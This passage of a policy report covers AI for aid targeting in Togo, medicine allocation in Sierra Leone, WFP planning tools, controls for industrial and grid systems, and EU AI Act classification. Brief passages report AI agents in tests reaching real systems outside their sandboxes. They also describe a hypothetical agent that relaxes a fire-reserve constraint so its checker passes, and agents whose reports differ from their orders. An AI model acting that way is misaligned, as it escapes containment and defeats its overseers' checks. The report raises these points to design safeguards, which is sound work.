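During the coronavirus pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to the poor but had no complete register of who they were. Aiken and colleagues worked with the government and GiveDirectly to develop a method for finding them, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images and survey data to find the poorest areas. A model trained on a phone survey then estimated how poor each mobile subscriber was from their phone use. The programme sent money by phone to the people in those areas whom the model ranked as poorest.

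The researchers measured exclusion errors, which are cases where someone poor enough to qualify gets nothing. Their method made fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government was considering, but it still missed many poor people. A full social registry would have missed fewer, but Togo didn't have one and couldn't have built one quickly. In a hypothetical programme with 100,000 eligible people, cutting the exclusion rate from 60% to 50% would help 10,000 more of them, while 50,000 would still get nothing. A model based on phone records also can't identify people who don't use a phone.

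Aiken and several of the same colleagues later studied the payments in a randomised trial. Surveys showed that the cash improved recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone data didn't show a similar benefit. The researchers think it is hard to detect short-term changes in well-being from phone data. This is a serious limitation in a disaster, because aid has to reach people who may have been comfortable a week earlier.

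The researchers found these errors only because they had surveys to compare with the model's choices. A payment log lists only the people who received money, so an agency can't use it to identify others who should have received it. The agency could survey a random sample of the people the model rejects and continue using the model only if the exclusion rate stays within a set limit.

The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data offers a review of predictive models before they are used in humanitarian work. The model's developers document its purpose, data and limits. Outside reviewers then examine the method, the plan for using the results, and the ethical risks. An agency could require this review before it lets a model trigger payouts. The review could also catch the problem that occurred at PJM, where staff couldn't act on a model's output. But reviewers can't observe how a model will perform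 in a future disaster, so the agency still needs to check the results after each payout.

### Testing on people who can't refuse

*Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) argues that aid agencies that try new technology in a crisis are often experimenting on the people they serve, without the protections that medical research requires. Someone who needs food can't freely refuse to give personal data in return for it. If the technology fails, that person bears most of the harm, and the agency and its supplier keep what they learned.

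One answer is to test the tools in routine events first. This works well for weather models, whose forecasts can be checked every day without anyone having to rely on them. Cal Fire can likewise test smoke detection on small fires that crews would put out anyway. Routine events are less useful for testing how a model allocates aid. A model trained on data from a normal year may produce wrong estimates from phone use after a flood has cut the power and scattered families, so a good record in an ordinary welfare programme would be weak evidence of how well it would work after the flood.

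Better testing also doesn't give people a way to refuse the use of their phone records, and even an accurate model may rely on records they never agreed to share. But an agency that rejects the model still has to decide who gets aid, and the method it chooses instead may leave out more of the poor, as the geographic alternatives in Togo would have.

The objection is therefore strongest where the model is the only route to help. An agency could let people opt out of the phone analysis without losing their chance of aid, and reserve part of the budget, say 10%, for those who apply in person. That would leave less money to distribute through the model, but people it had missed could still get help. Their applications would also show the agency some of the people the model misses, but not all, because some will never apply.

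## What has happened in essential-goods supply chains?

Like the cash programme in Togo, an agency that supplies medicines has too little to give and better records of the people it reached than of those it missed. Its planners must decide how much to order, where to store it and whom to supply first. A trial in Sierra Leone measured how much software can improve the decision about whom to supply first. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from agencies and vendors reporting savings from their own tools.

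### Why mistakes surface late

Sierra Leone sends free medicines for pregnant women and young children to its public clinics once a quarter. If planners send a clinic only two months' supply of oxytocin, which controls bleeding after childbirth, staff may not notice the mistake until the drug runs out, a month before the next delivery. Another clinic may meanwhile have more oxytocin than it can use before the expiry date. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* that public clinics are the only free source of these medicines. A patient whose clinic has run out has to pay a private seller or go without.

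The clinic's records can then hide the mistake. Suppose two clinics each need 100 boxes a month, but one receives only 50, hands them all out and records consumption of 50. If a planner divides next month's 150 boxes in proportion to recorded consumption, the clinics will again get 100 and 50. The forecast will look accurate, but the undersupplied clinic will still meet only half its patients' needs.

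### Training a forecast for the decision it serves

Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency used to plan with a spreadsheet that averaged each clinic's consumption over the previous three months. This average lags behind seasonal changes in diseases such as malaria, so district pharmacists often adjusted the results by hand. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfulfilled. Requests went unfulfilled even when the country had enough stock in total. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 10% of the clinics that had run out before were still short, while 22% of those with stock had more than they needed.

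Chung and her colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Sierra Leone's government, replaced the spreadsheet with a tool that works in four steps:

1. It collects each clinic's monthly records and discards those that don't add up. For training, it also leaves out months in which the clinic ran out, because consumption then understates demand.
2. It forecasts demand with a model that learns from all the clinics together, since no clinic had more than 37 months of data on any product. If well-documented clinics need more malaria drugs in the rainy season, the model can apply that pattern to a clinic with few records.
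3. Where records are poor, it pulls the forecast towards a simpler estimate based on how many women and children live nearby.
4. It divides the central stock so that the total expected unmet demand is as small as possible.

For each clinic and product, the quantity to minimise is:

unmet demand = max(demand − stock on hand − new allocation, 0)

Demand is uncertain, so the tool averages this over many possible levels. In effect, each box goes where a patient is most likely to need it, so a clinic with a 30% chance of needing one more box gets it before a clinic with a 10% chance.

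The team also trained the forecasting model to improve this allocation, an approach called decision-aware learning. If a clinic has 500 boxes and needs about 100, a forecast that is wrong by 50 changes nothing, because the clinic needs no delivery either way. If a clinic has 20 boxes and needs 100, the same error could leave it 50 boxes short. Ordinary training penalises both errors equally. The team first trained a model this way, used it for a trial allocation and identified the clinics that would probably still run short. They then trained the model again with more weight on errors at those clinics.

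*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, a 2022 paper, had tested the idea on past records of eight medicines at 1,040 facilities. In a later back-test of the full tool, Chung and colleagues found that it left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet, but only 5% less than the same tool trained in the ordinary way. It left 27% less than simply dividing the stock by population, which implies that that rule alone would have removed about 97% of the spreadsheet's unmet demand. The government's old spreadsheet was therefore easy to beat, and a country with a better one should expect a smaller gain.

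The tool also delivered less in the field than the back-test had predicted. If 42% of demand had gone unmet, cutting that unmet demand by 98% would have raised consumption by about 71%, but the actual increase was 19%. The comparison is rough because requests aren't the same as demand.

### A randomised rollout

In May 2023 the government introduced the tool in 5 of its 16 districts, chosen at random. It had already fixed the amounts for the other 11, so the tool couldn't help the 5 at their expense. The tool was advisory, and planners received its allocations in a familiar format and could change any figure.

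To estimate the effect, the researchers compared the five districts with a weighted mix of clinics elsewhere whose consumption had followed a similar path before the trial. For example, if consumption rose from 100 to 113 with the tool and fell from 100 to 95 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a 19% increase (113/95 = 1.19), the same as the trial's actual result.

The table shows how the effect varied. The ranges are approximate and follow from the published standard errors.

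| Group | Facilities, with and without the tool | Change in consumption | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,058 | +19% | +4% to +34% |
| Hospitals and larger health centres | 215 | +36% | +1% to +71% |
| Small health posts | 843 | +10% | −4% to +24% |
| Rural | 973 | +19% | +4% to +34% |
| Urban | 85 | +24% | −40% to +88% |
| Ran out of a product at least once before the trial | 811 | +32% | +8% to +56% |

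Most of the alternative analyses gave an overall increase of 15% to 30%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one statistical method. Its size is less certain, because the government assigned whole districts, and clinics in the same district share a pharmacist and a delivery round. The true ranges may therefore be wider than these.

Consumption is also an indirect measure, because clinics don't record the patients they turn away. It rises when more people get medicine they need, but it would also rise if well-stocked clinics handed out more than necessary. The researchers found no sign of this in the clinics' monthly totals, but when they allowed for some distortion anyway, the estimated effect fell to 16%.

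The government extended the tool to every district from the third quarter of 2023, although deliveries in three of the five trial districts had finished only at the end of July. That was quick by the standards of the gates described earlier, but defensible, because planners kept their authority and the alternative was a spreadsheet that worked badly. The expansion also ended the clean comparison, since no district was left without the tool. In the fourth quarter the government made no allocation because donors had supplied too little, a shortage that no allocation method could have fixed.

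The tool now covers more than 70 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*. The trial covered 36 that the agency distributed regularly and had enough records for, so the 19% gain is weaker evidence for products without such a history. The programme continues, and Kamuskay (2026), in *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines*, reports a new distribution in November 2026.

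Running the tool costs $30 a month in server fees. Chung and colleagues calculate a cost of $5.24 for each year of healthy life gained, but this counts only the server, not the medicines, the researchers' work or the weeks they spent training staff.

### Did the planners check the advice?

Planners' final allocations matched the tool's at rates of 89% to 100%, depending on the district. In Tonkolili they changed almost nothing, while elsewhere they adjusted some figures, for instance when data were out of date or they wanted a larger reserve. The researchers regard the close match as a sign of acceptance.

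But close agreement could also mean that planners had stopped checking the recommendations. Knowledge at Wharton reports that local officials had worried about losing their jobs to the tool, or being blamed if it went wrong. Such officials might find it safer to accept a recommendation than to overrule it. The agency could test whether planners were still checking by planting a few wrong allocations, as suggested earlier for control-room staff.

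### Fairness when records are missing

Some products had hardly any usable data. Before the trial, about 98% of entries for one antacid were missing in the comparison districts, while entries for zinc tablets were complete. Gaps also tend to be worse in poorer areas, where clinics lack staff to file reports. A model trained only on complete records will therefore have the most data on the clinics that already work best.

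The population estimate corrects part of this bias. The researchers used satellite images and travel times to work out which clinic people would go to, then used census data to estimate how many were women and children. They also found that the tool hadn't changed how often clinics failed to report. Among products whose gaps were similar in both groups, the increase in consumption was 18%.

It is less clear whether the poorest gained. As evidence that they did, the researchers cite the 32% rise at facilities that had run out of something before. But 77% of the facilities (811 of 1,058) had run out of something before, so being in this group isn't a close measure of poverty. The result for rural facilities is better evidence, though 92% of the sample counts as rural.

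Fairness also depends on the goal that officials choose. If the tool minimised the number of clinics that ran out, it could leave a few large hospitals with nothing to keep many small clinics stocked. Minimising unmet demand avoids this, but it favours places where people already go for treatment. The research team had considered putting rural clinics first. *Behind the Paper*, a first-person account of the project, explains that field visits changed their minds, because small clinics were often closed and patients travelled to larger ones.

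That reasoning helps patients who can travel more than those who can't. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes*, on AI in southern Africa, warns that measures of need that seem objective may reflect who can reach a clinic and which clinics have working digital systems.

An agency could limit the harm by setting a floor on each district's allocation. Suppose two districts with equal populations share 1,000 boxes, but one accounts for only 30% of recorded consumption because many of its clinics don't report. Allocating by recorded consumption would give it 300 boxes. A floor of 80% of its population share would guarantee it 400. If the records were right, up to 100 boxes would go where patients were less likely to need them, so officials would have to weigh that risk against the protection.

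Better records would reduce the need for such a floor. The charity Concern Worldwide found that supervision, spot checks and refresher training made stock data in Sierra Leone more accurate. These measures take longer than installing software, but the software depends on the accurate data they produce.

### The World Food Programme's savings

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, uses planning software on a larger scale. According to WFP, its Optimus tool helps staff choose what goes into a food ration, where to buy it and how to deliver it. These choices affect one another. A cheaper grain may cost more overall if it has to come through a distant port, and changing the grain may mean changing the rest of the ration to keep it nutritious.

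WFP uses a newer tool, SCOUT, to plan how it buys, stores and moves food before the food reaches the countries that need it. WFP reports that SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024 by replanning the supply of one commodity in West Africa, then $4.2 million in 2025. Starting with one commodity in one region follows the phased approach, since planners could compare the new plan with a supply chain they knew well.

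The savings are harder to judge because they all come from people describing their own agency's tools or from papers about them:

- A WFP interviewee told Devex, in *How the World Food Programme is using AI*, that Optimus had saved $50 million and that 20 countries had used it.
- *UN World Food Programme*, a 2022 paper on the agency's analytics, credits a decade of investment in planning with more than $150 million.
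- WFP expects SCOUT to save over $25 million a year as it expands. That is about six times its 2025 saving.

The agency's own accounts differ slightly on whether SCOUT took two years or 18 months to save $6.2 million. Its comparisons of savings with food aid differ much more. The $6.2 million would feed 300,000 people for a month, or about $21 each, while the $150 million would support two million people for a year, or about $6 each per month. Rations and prices vary, so both may be right, but the number of people fed isn't a reliable way to compare the tools.

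A planning tool's saving is the difference between the cost of the plan staff carried out and the estimated cost of a plan they didn't use. If that estimate comes from the tool's own model, the optimizer's curse can inflate the saving. WFP could avoid this by using SCOUT for randomly chosen shipments and planning the rest in the usual way.

People still make the decisions. The WFP Innovation Accelerator's *2025 Highlights* describes SCOUT as helping the agency decide where to buy, store and send food, so it works in advisory mode. A planner who knows that a road is about to close, or that a donor's money can be spent only in one country, can reject a plan that ignores this.

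### When can a better forecast replace stock?

Some tools save money by reducing stock. IT-Online's *Accelerated AI adoption could strengthen African health supply chains* (2026) summarises a survey by the consultancy Salient Advisory. One vendor reported 20% lower stock at private pharmacies in Morocco, and another reported a $38 million cut in planned purchases in Ethiopia. Salient warns that self-reported results from a few deployments don't justify adoption at scale. Reducing stock also counts as a saving only if patients can still get their medicine.

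A simple example shows the risk. A warehouse waits nine days for each delivery, and its daily demand forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 100 units. If the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the buffer it needs for a 95% chance of not running out during the wait is:

1.645 × 100 × √9 = 494 units

A vendor then offers a model with a claimed error of 60 units. The same formula gives a buffer of 296, so the manager can release 198 units. The table shows the chance of not running out with each buffer for different actual errors.

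| True daily error | Buffer of 494 | Buffer of 296 |
|---|---|---|
| 60, as the vendor claims | 99.7% | 95% |
| 100, no better than the old forecast | 95% | 84% |
| 200, in a crisis | 79% | 69% |
| 200, with every day wrong in the same direction by the same amount | 61% | 57% |

In an ordinary crisis (the third row), the smaller buffer raises the chance of running out from 21% to 31% and the average shortage per delivery from about 69 units to 120. The last row is worse because forecast errors no longer cancel out from day to day. An epidemic can push demand above the forecast every day for weeks, and then neither buffer gives much protection.

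The manager should therefore check the claimed error under stress before releasing any stock. One way is to train the model without the worst periods on record, then test it on them. If it passes, the manager could release 50 units at a time and monitor the error for a full year to cover every season. The check should come first because releasing stock is hard to reverse. Returning to the old forecast takes a minute, but replacing the stock takes at least nine days, and in a crisis every other warehouse will be ordering too.

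### What 2020 did to demand forecasts

The coronavirus pandemic severely tested the models used to forecast demand for essential goods. In March 2020 households in many countries bought far more masks, flour and toilet paper than usual, and hospitals competed for protective equipment. Past sales gave the models little basis for predicting either. In May, MIT Technology Review reported that bulk orders had broken the automatic stock system of a company supplying sauces to shops in India, and that its sales forecasts no longer matched what people were buying.

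Forecasts based on recent sales can fail again when the rush ends. Suppose a shop normally sells 1,000 packs a week, sells 4,000 in each of two panic weeks, and then sells 500 because its customers have full cupboards. After the second panic week, a four-week average predicts sales of 2,500, five times what the shop then sells. A system that ordered automatically from such forecasts would buy too little during the panic and too much afterwards.

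These failures support keeping a buffer, but they don't show that AI forecasts were worse than older ones, since a three-month average would have missed the surge too. The failures also show a weakness in the stress test. A manager who tested a model in 2019 on the worst weeks of the previous decade would have found nothing like March 2020, so for essential goods, some of the buffer should stay even after the model passes. The manager also needs a rule for suspending automatic orders, such as when errors exceed twice the claimed standard deviation three days in a row.

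### Language-model agents that order stock

Shops and warehouses have long used fixed rules to order stock automatically. Under one common rule, the system orders enough to bring the total of goods on the shelf and in transit up to a target level. Researchers are now testing whether language-model agents can do better.

In one design from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional program first calculates a recommended order from past demand, the delivery time and the relative cost of having too much or too little stock, and caps it to keep the flow of goods stable. The language model then chooses the final order based on this recommendation, the current stock and its own notes from earlier periods.

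This reverses the division of work in Grid-Mind, where conventional software decides whether a connection passes. The agent might make good use of information the formula ignores, such as news of a cholera outbreak, but it can also overrule a sound calculation. For medicines, a run-time guard could keep the agent's order within a fixed distance of the recommendation, with more room to increase the order than to reduce it. A person would need to be able to lift this limit in an emergency.

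*AIM-Bench* (2025) tests whether such agents share people's biases when demand, delivery times and partners' behaviour are all uncertain. One well-known human bias is to order too close to average demand. If being one unit short costs nine times as much as having one left over, the best order covers demand 90% of the time. With average demand of 900 and a standard deviation of 300, that means ordering about 1,284 units. A buyer who orders 1,000, closer to the average, covers demand only 63% of the time.

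Another benchmark, *STOCKTAKE* (2026), measures the gap between what agents perceive and what they do. An agent could, for example, correctly report that demand has doubled and then repeat last week's order. A manager who read only the agent's report would approve the order, so tests need to score the orders themselves.

These benchmarks belong to the offline phase, and shadow mode would be a natural next step. It suits stock control better than a water tank, because customer demand would mostly have been the same if the agent's orders had been placed. An engineer can replay the proposed orders against recorded sales and calculate how much stock would have been left each day. The replay is unreliable for weeks when the shelves were empty, because sales then understate demand, and a bad order does the most harm in those weeks.

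## What makes it hard to connect AI to existing infrastructure?

A water company that wants AI to schedule its pumps has to get data out of equipment that may be decades old, and then find a safe way to send decisions back. A stock-ordering agent, by contrast, can work from sales records that a shop already keeps.

Suppose the company wants to fill a 500 m³ tank when electricity is cheap. A 20-year-old programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the water level and switches the pumps on and off. Its readings go to an archive at the plant, then through the office network to a model that runs there or in a vendor's cloud. The model sends back a target level for the tank.

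### Readings without labels

According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a programmable logic controller (PLC) repeatedly copies all its inputs, runs its program on that copy and then updates its outputs, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. An old program may store a tank's water level as a number with no unit. A value of 342 could mean 3.42 m of water or 34.2% full, which would be 1.71 m in a tank 5 m deep. The explanation may exist only on an old drawing or in an engineer's memory. If a technician fitted a new sensor in 2015 and changed the scale, a model trained on the whole archive would learn from readings on two different scales.

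Archives can also lose detail. Suppose a fault pushes the pressure in a pipe from 4 to 12 bar for ten seconds. An archive that keeps hourly averages would show a rise of about 0.02 bar, so a model trained on it couldn't learn to predict such surges. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that rare, safety-related cases are hard to capture in industrial data, and that preparing the data requires the operators' expertise.

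This preparation can take longer than the analysis. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes grid studies in which experts spend most of their time preparing data, setting up models and writing reports, while the calculation is fast. If a study takes eight hours and the calculation accounts for ten minutes, making the calculation instant would save only 2% of the time.

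Collecting more data can strain old equipment. A slow serial line may carry about 960 bytes a second. In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, data collection may use no more than 80% of a company's network capacity. If the company applied that limit to all traffic on such a line, and normal control already used 70% of the line's capacity, the AI system could use 96 bytes a second. That is enough for 48 two-byte readings, before counting the addresses and error checks sent with them.

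An infrastructure company may not have a full list of its devices. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2026) warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. Staff therefore usually have to identify devices by monitoring their traffic, but some vendors' proprietary protocols are hard to decode.

### One way out, and a narrow way back

Companies usually separate OT from the office network so that an intruder who gets into the email can't easily reach the pumps. An AI system that logged into the plant to fetch data would open a permanent route through that barrier. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore recommend sending selected data out of the plant without giving the AI system standing access to the plant. If the data go on to a business network, the agencies suggest one-way transfers through an intermediate store that the company audits. A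 data diode, whose hardware lets data through in only one direction, can enforce the one-way transfer.

A one-way path is enough for forecasts and advice, because an operator can read the model's target level on a separate screen and enter it by hand. Automatic control also needs a path for the target back into the OT network. The company could run the model inside the OT network, but it would then have to bring every model update into that network. Or it could build a gateway that accepts only a single number, a target level between 2 and 4.5 m. The gateway exposes much less of the plant than general remote access does, but engineers have to design and test it for that plant.

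The gateway matters more when the controller can't check who sent a command. CISA reports that most operational technology networks run without authentication or encryption. A programmable logic controller on such a network may act on any correctly formatted message, whether it came from an engineer, an AI system or an intruder. A zero-trust network, by contrast, checks each access request against identity, context and risk, on the assumption that an intruder is already inside.

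CISA considers applying office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology (OT) neither reasonable nor feasible. A strict access system could lock an engineer out of the pumps during a flood, so CISA insists on emergency access. It also generally prefers signing messages to encrypting them. A signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. If the certificate expires, the message is still readable and the plant can keep running. If a controller can't support either method, a separate gateway can add the protection. For remote access, CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that checks people's identity before they enter the OT network.

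Authentication doesn't have to slow a controller much. In tests reported in *AMORT-V1* (2026), generating an authentication code in every cycle added about 5 microseconds on a 1.5 GHz processor, and each cycle had a deadline of 10 milliseconds. The controller met that deadline in all 210,000 cycles across the test configurations. A 20-year-old programmable logic controller would probably be much slower, so the result is more relevant to replacement equipment.

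Giving the AI system its own identity also helps investigators after an incident. CISA notes that operators in some plants share a privileged account. If the AI system used it too, investigators might not be able to tell whether the software or a person had lowered the tank level. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for logs that identify the AI separately from people and other machines and record its inputs and outputs, with the times of both. The gates described earlier depend on such logs, because a company can't count an AI system's failures without separating them from its staff's.

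### Relying on a vendor's cloud

Some new operational technology (OT) devices come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to ask whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over when its AI features are on or off. They also want vendors to disclose where they host their models and to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

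A cloud service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The waterworks could keep running during outages with a good local fallback, but it would need to test that fallback with the connection cut. Cloud processing can also add delay.

Sending data to a vendor can also expose information that helps an attacker. Network diagrams and control logic remain useful to an attacker for years. A single pressure reading soon loses its value, but a model trained on many readings may retain patterns of the plant's activity. A contract can forbid the vendor to train on the company's data, but it is harder for the company to check that the vendor complies than to check that a data diode works.

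### From milliseconds to minutes

A pump schedule can usually wait a few minutes, but some jobs on a power grid can't. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) reports that a small neural network took 7.32 microseconds to classify a fault from each set of measurements, with a new set due every 5 milliseconds. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025) reports that an agent using a language model to handle requests about a local grid took 7.8 seconds on average for questions about the grid's state and 40.7 seconds for the most complex analyses.

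Frequency control falls between protection and dispatch in how quickly it must respond. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) gives a limit of 30 seconds for Europe's frequency containment reserve and 700 milliseconds for the Nordic fast reserve, which supports the grid when its frequency drops below 49.7 Hz. *Thinking fast and slow* (2026) puts dispatch decisions on a timescale of minutes, and *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, uses a 15-minute cycle.

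| Job | Time available | Share used by the small network | Share used by the language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 5 milliseconds between sets of measurements | 0.15% | About 1,600 to 8,100 times the limit |
| Nordic fast reserve | 700 milliseconds | 0.001% | 11 to 58 times the limit |
| Frequency containment reserve | 30 seconds | Under 0.0001% | 26% to 136% |
| Dispatch | 15 minutes | Negligible | 0.9% to 4.5% |

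The table compares the two systems' speed, not their usefulness, because they do different work. The small network's time excludes collecting the measurements and sending the result, and the agent's averages don't show its slowest answers. *GridMind* (2025) reports times under 10 seconds for one language model on standard test grids, though that model's times also varied the most. Language models are still far too slow to meet the deadlines for protection. In dispatch, however, even several language models working together, which took 175 seconds on average, would leave about 12 minutes for checks.

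Slow planning software can still support a fast service if a simpler program responds to the signal. Constantinescu and Atienza built a system that cuts the power used by graphics processors when the grid needs help. Its predictive layers work over seconds and hours. When a grid signal arrives, a program of fewer than 400 lines bypasses them, looks up a target in a precomputed table, and lowers the processors' power limits. In 90 trials on three processors, power reached the new target in about 97 milliseconds at the median and 101 at worst.

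Without the bypass, the median was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds, partly because the software paused to clear its memory. A 250-millisecond delay would still meet the Nordic limit, so the trials don't prove that the bypass was essential, but they show why an operator should measure the slowest responses as well as the typical one.

CISA and ASD's ACSC judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, because the models are unreliable and can invent answers. Language models would also be too slow for many of these decisions. In an example from the smart-grid tutorial, GPT-4o calculated four electrical quantities for a group of loads and gave one as 100, although its other answers implied 154.7. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but an operator would still need a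 way to catch them.

Like Grid-Mind, the system in the tutorial leaves calculations to conventional solvers, but it also checks every figure in its final answer against the solvers' results. If the check fails, the system reports the failure instead of repairing the answer. In a test of electric-car charging, an agent built this way broke no hard physical limit on 20 benchmark days, while a language model working alone exceeded the site's 50 kW cap.

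CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delay. A person can't approve an action that must happen within 700 milliseconds, so following this advice means leaving the fastest jobs mostly to conventional controls, perhaps with AI setting their targets in advance.

### Updating equipment that is supposed to stay the same

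Engineers often certify a fixed version of a controller, but an AI model needs retraining as conditions change. CISA describes how a change to operational technology goes through reviews of its engineering, safety, physical fit, and effect on operations and maintenance. Managers then authorise it, and staff back up the whole system before and after the change. Updates often have to wait for scheduled downtime, and adding software to an old device may breach its warranty.

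Suppose the waterworks can stop its pumps for maintenance only in April and October. If staff discover in May that a model inside the PLC has drifted, they may have to wait five months to replace it. If the model runs on a separate computer, and the PLC accepts only target levels within fixed limits, engineers can replace the model without touching the PLC. The new version would still return to shadow mode under this report's sample gate, but the company wouldn't have to recertify the PLC each time.

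CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. This is harder with old equipment. CISA acknowledges that companies can't always test even ordinary patches outside the live system, and that doing so may cost too much. The waterworks might find a used PLC of the same model, but tests on it wouldn't reveal a sticking valve at the plant.

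The December 2025 guidance doesn't suggest values for the thresholds at which a plant should return to non-AI operation. The waterworks might return to its old fixed schedule in any of these cases:

- The latest reading is more than five minutes old.
- The tank falls below 2 m.
- The model's forecast of the water level is wrong by more than 20 cm for an hour.

The equipment that checks these conditions should sit inside the plant, so that it still works when the link to the model fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC want companies to expand their existing safety and incident plans to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and the procedure for bypassing or replacing it.

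### Permission for a goal

Existing systems mostly authorise single actions, such as opening a breaker or changing a setting. An agent receives a goal and chooses the actions itself, so Zhang and colleagues argue that approving each action separately isn't enough.

Suppose a water company tells an agent to keep at least 150 m³ of water for firefighting and spend no more than €200 on electricity that day. In a heatwave, there may be no schedule that meets both conditions. A conventional optimiser with fixed constraints would report that it had found no solution, but the agent might lower the reserve to 120 m³ and find a schedule that fits. If a checker uses the agent's revised version of the problem, the schedule will pass. The agent may be permitted to send every pump command in the schedule, even though nobody authorised it to reduce the fire reserve.

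Zhang and colleagues describe other failures that can occur even when each action is permitted individually. A series of switching actions may leave the grid unprotected partway through, even if the grid is secure at the end. If agents can delegate work to one another, two of them might promise the same 10 MW of battery power to different buyers, so the records show 20 MW of reserve.

To prevent such failures, Zhang and colleagues want an agent's permission to specify which kinds of problem the agent may pose, which constraints it may relax, which limits every step must respect, and how much it may promise to others. A separate component would block anything outside those terms. The water company could let its agent exceed the electricity budget by 20% but forbid it to change the fire reserve. The paper presents its eight types of failure as predictions, because such agents have so far worked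 only on simulators.

It also argues that an agent has to handle a whole task to be useful, from interpreting the goal to carrying out the plan. Deployment could still start small, because the proposed scheme includes levels at which a person approves the agent's work. At those levels, the agent could prepare a complete plan before anyone lets it act. The paper would also require evidence from rare conditions before raising an agent's autonomy, and new checks whenever its memory or tools change.

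The smart-grid tutorial suggests a simpler distinction between tools that only read or calculate and tools that change something. An operator could give an agent the first kind early, and require simulations, fixed rules or human approval to check commands, schedule changes and market bids. Picault and Goubet would also match an agent's tools to its user's role, so that someone in grid operations couldn't use the tools planners use to change the structure of the grid model.

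Such permissions are useful only if the agent can't get around them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. Operators should therefore enforce these permissions with network equipment, access credentials and gateways that the agent can't change.

### What "as infrastructure permits" means at a particular site

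A company with enough money can remove many of these obstacles by labeling its archive, fitting better sensors, buying protocol converters and building a test system. CISA recommends using procurement to move gradually away from old equipment, since newer components can support security logs, secure communication and access control. But a company with 1,000 controllers that each last 25 years normally replaces only 40 a year. It could spend more to replace them faster, although each replacement would still need a review and possibly an outage.

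Other obstacles require new designs, such as a return path that accepts only the intended command, a way to retrain models without changing certified controls, and permissions that cover an agent's goal. The company also can't pay to recover surges that an archive averaged away years ago, so it has to simulate them or start recording in more detail and wait for new ones.

The equipment at each site therefore limits how much authority an AI system can have there, even if it has worked well elsewhere. Each phase adds requirements to those before it:

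| Phase | What the site needs |
|---|---|
| Offline test | Labelled records and a realistic test system |
| Shadow mode | Live data pushed out of the OT network, and a log |
| Advisory mode | A way to show staff the advice in time for them to check it |
| Human-approved control | A restricted return path, and a separate identity for the AI system |
| Bounded automatic control | Response times measured at their worst, plus a run-time guard and a fallback that work with the outside link cut |
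| Wider domain | All of the above at every new site |

The water company might let the same model control a new pumping station automatically within set limits, but only advise operators at the old one. If the old station's programmable logic controller (PLC) is due for replacement in 2031, the company can fit a gateway now or have its operators enter the target levels by hand until then.

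## Who approves, pays for and answers for each phase?

A water company with the right gateway to let software set its tank levels must still find out whether the law allows this, who will pay for the trials, and who will answer for the damage if a tank runs dry. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 settles some of these questions for systems it classes as high-risk. The United States has no comparable federal law. Utilities there work under binding rules that mostly predate AI agents, alongside a growing body of voluntary guidance.

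### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes two kinds of software that matter in disasters: software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and software that ranks emergency calls or decides where to send crews first.

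The supply of food and medicines isn't on the list. A bad allocation by a tool like Sierra Leone's could leave a maternity ward without oxytocin, but a European version would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because it divides stock among clinics and doesn't assess individual patients.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July, defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

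Under that wording, limits enforced by other equipment could change a system's legal class. If the sample battery's separate controller works and every hospital nearby has backup power, a failure of the AI system costs money but endangers nobody, so the system probably isn't high-risk. An AI system that dispatches power for a whole region probably is high-risk. No court can have tested this reading yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

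The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on its draft guidelines:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of likely outages |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
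| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing anything |
| Heating | No example given | Robots that patrol a heating plant and only detect problems |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

The two kinds of electricity system in the table are hard to tell apart because both monitor the grid and inform people, so a vendor could describe one product either way. The Commission also leaves out software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to any harm too indirect. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. Most tools that grid operators use today, such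 as ERCOT's forecasts, would fall outside it.

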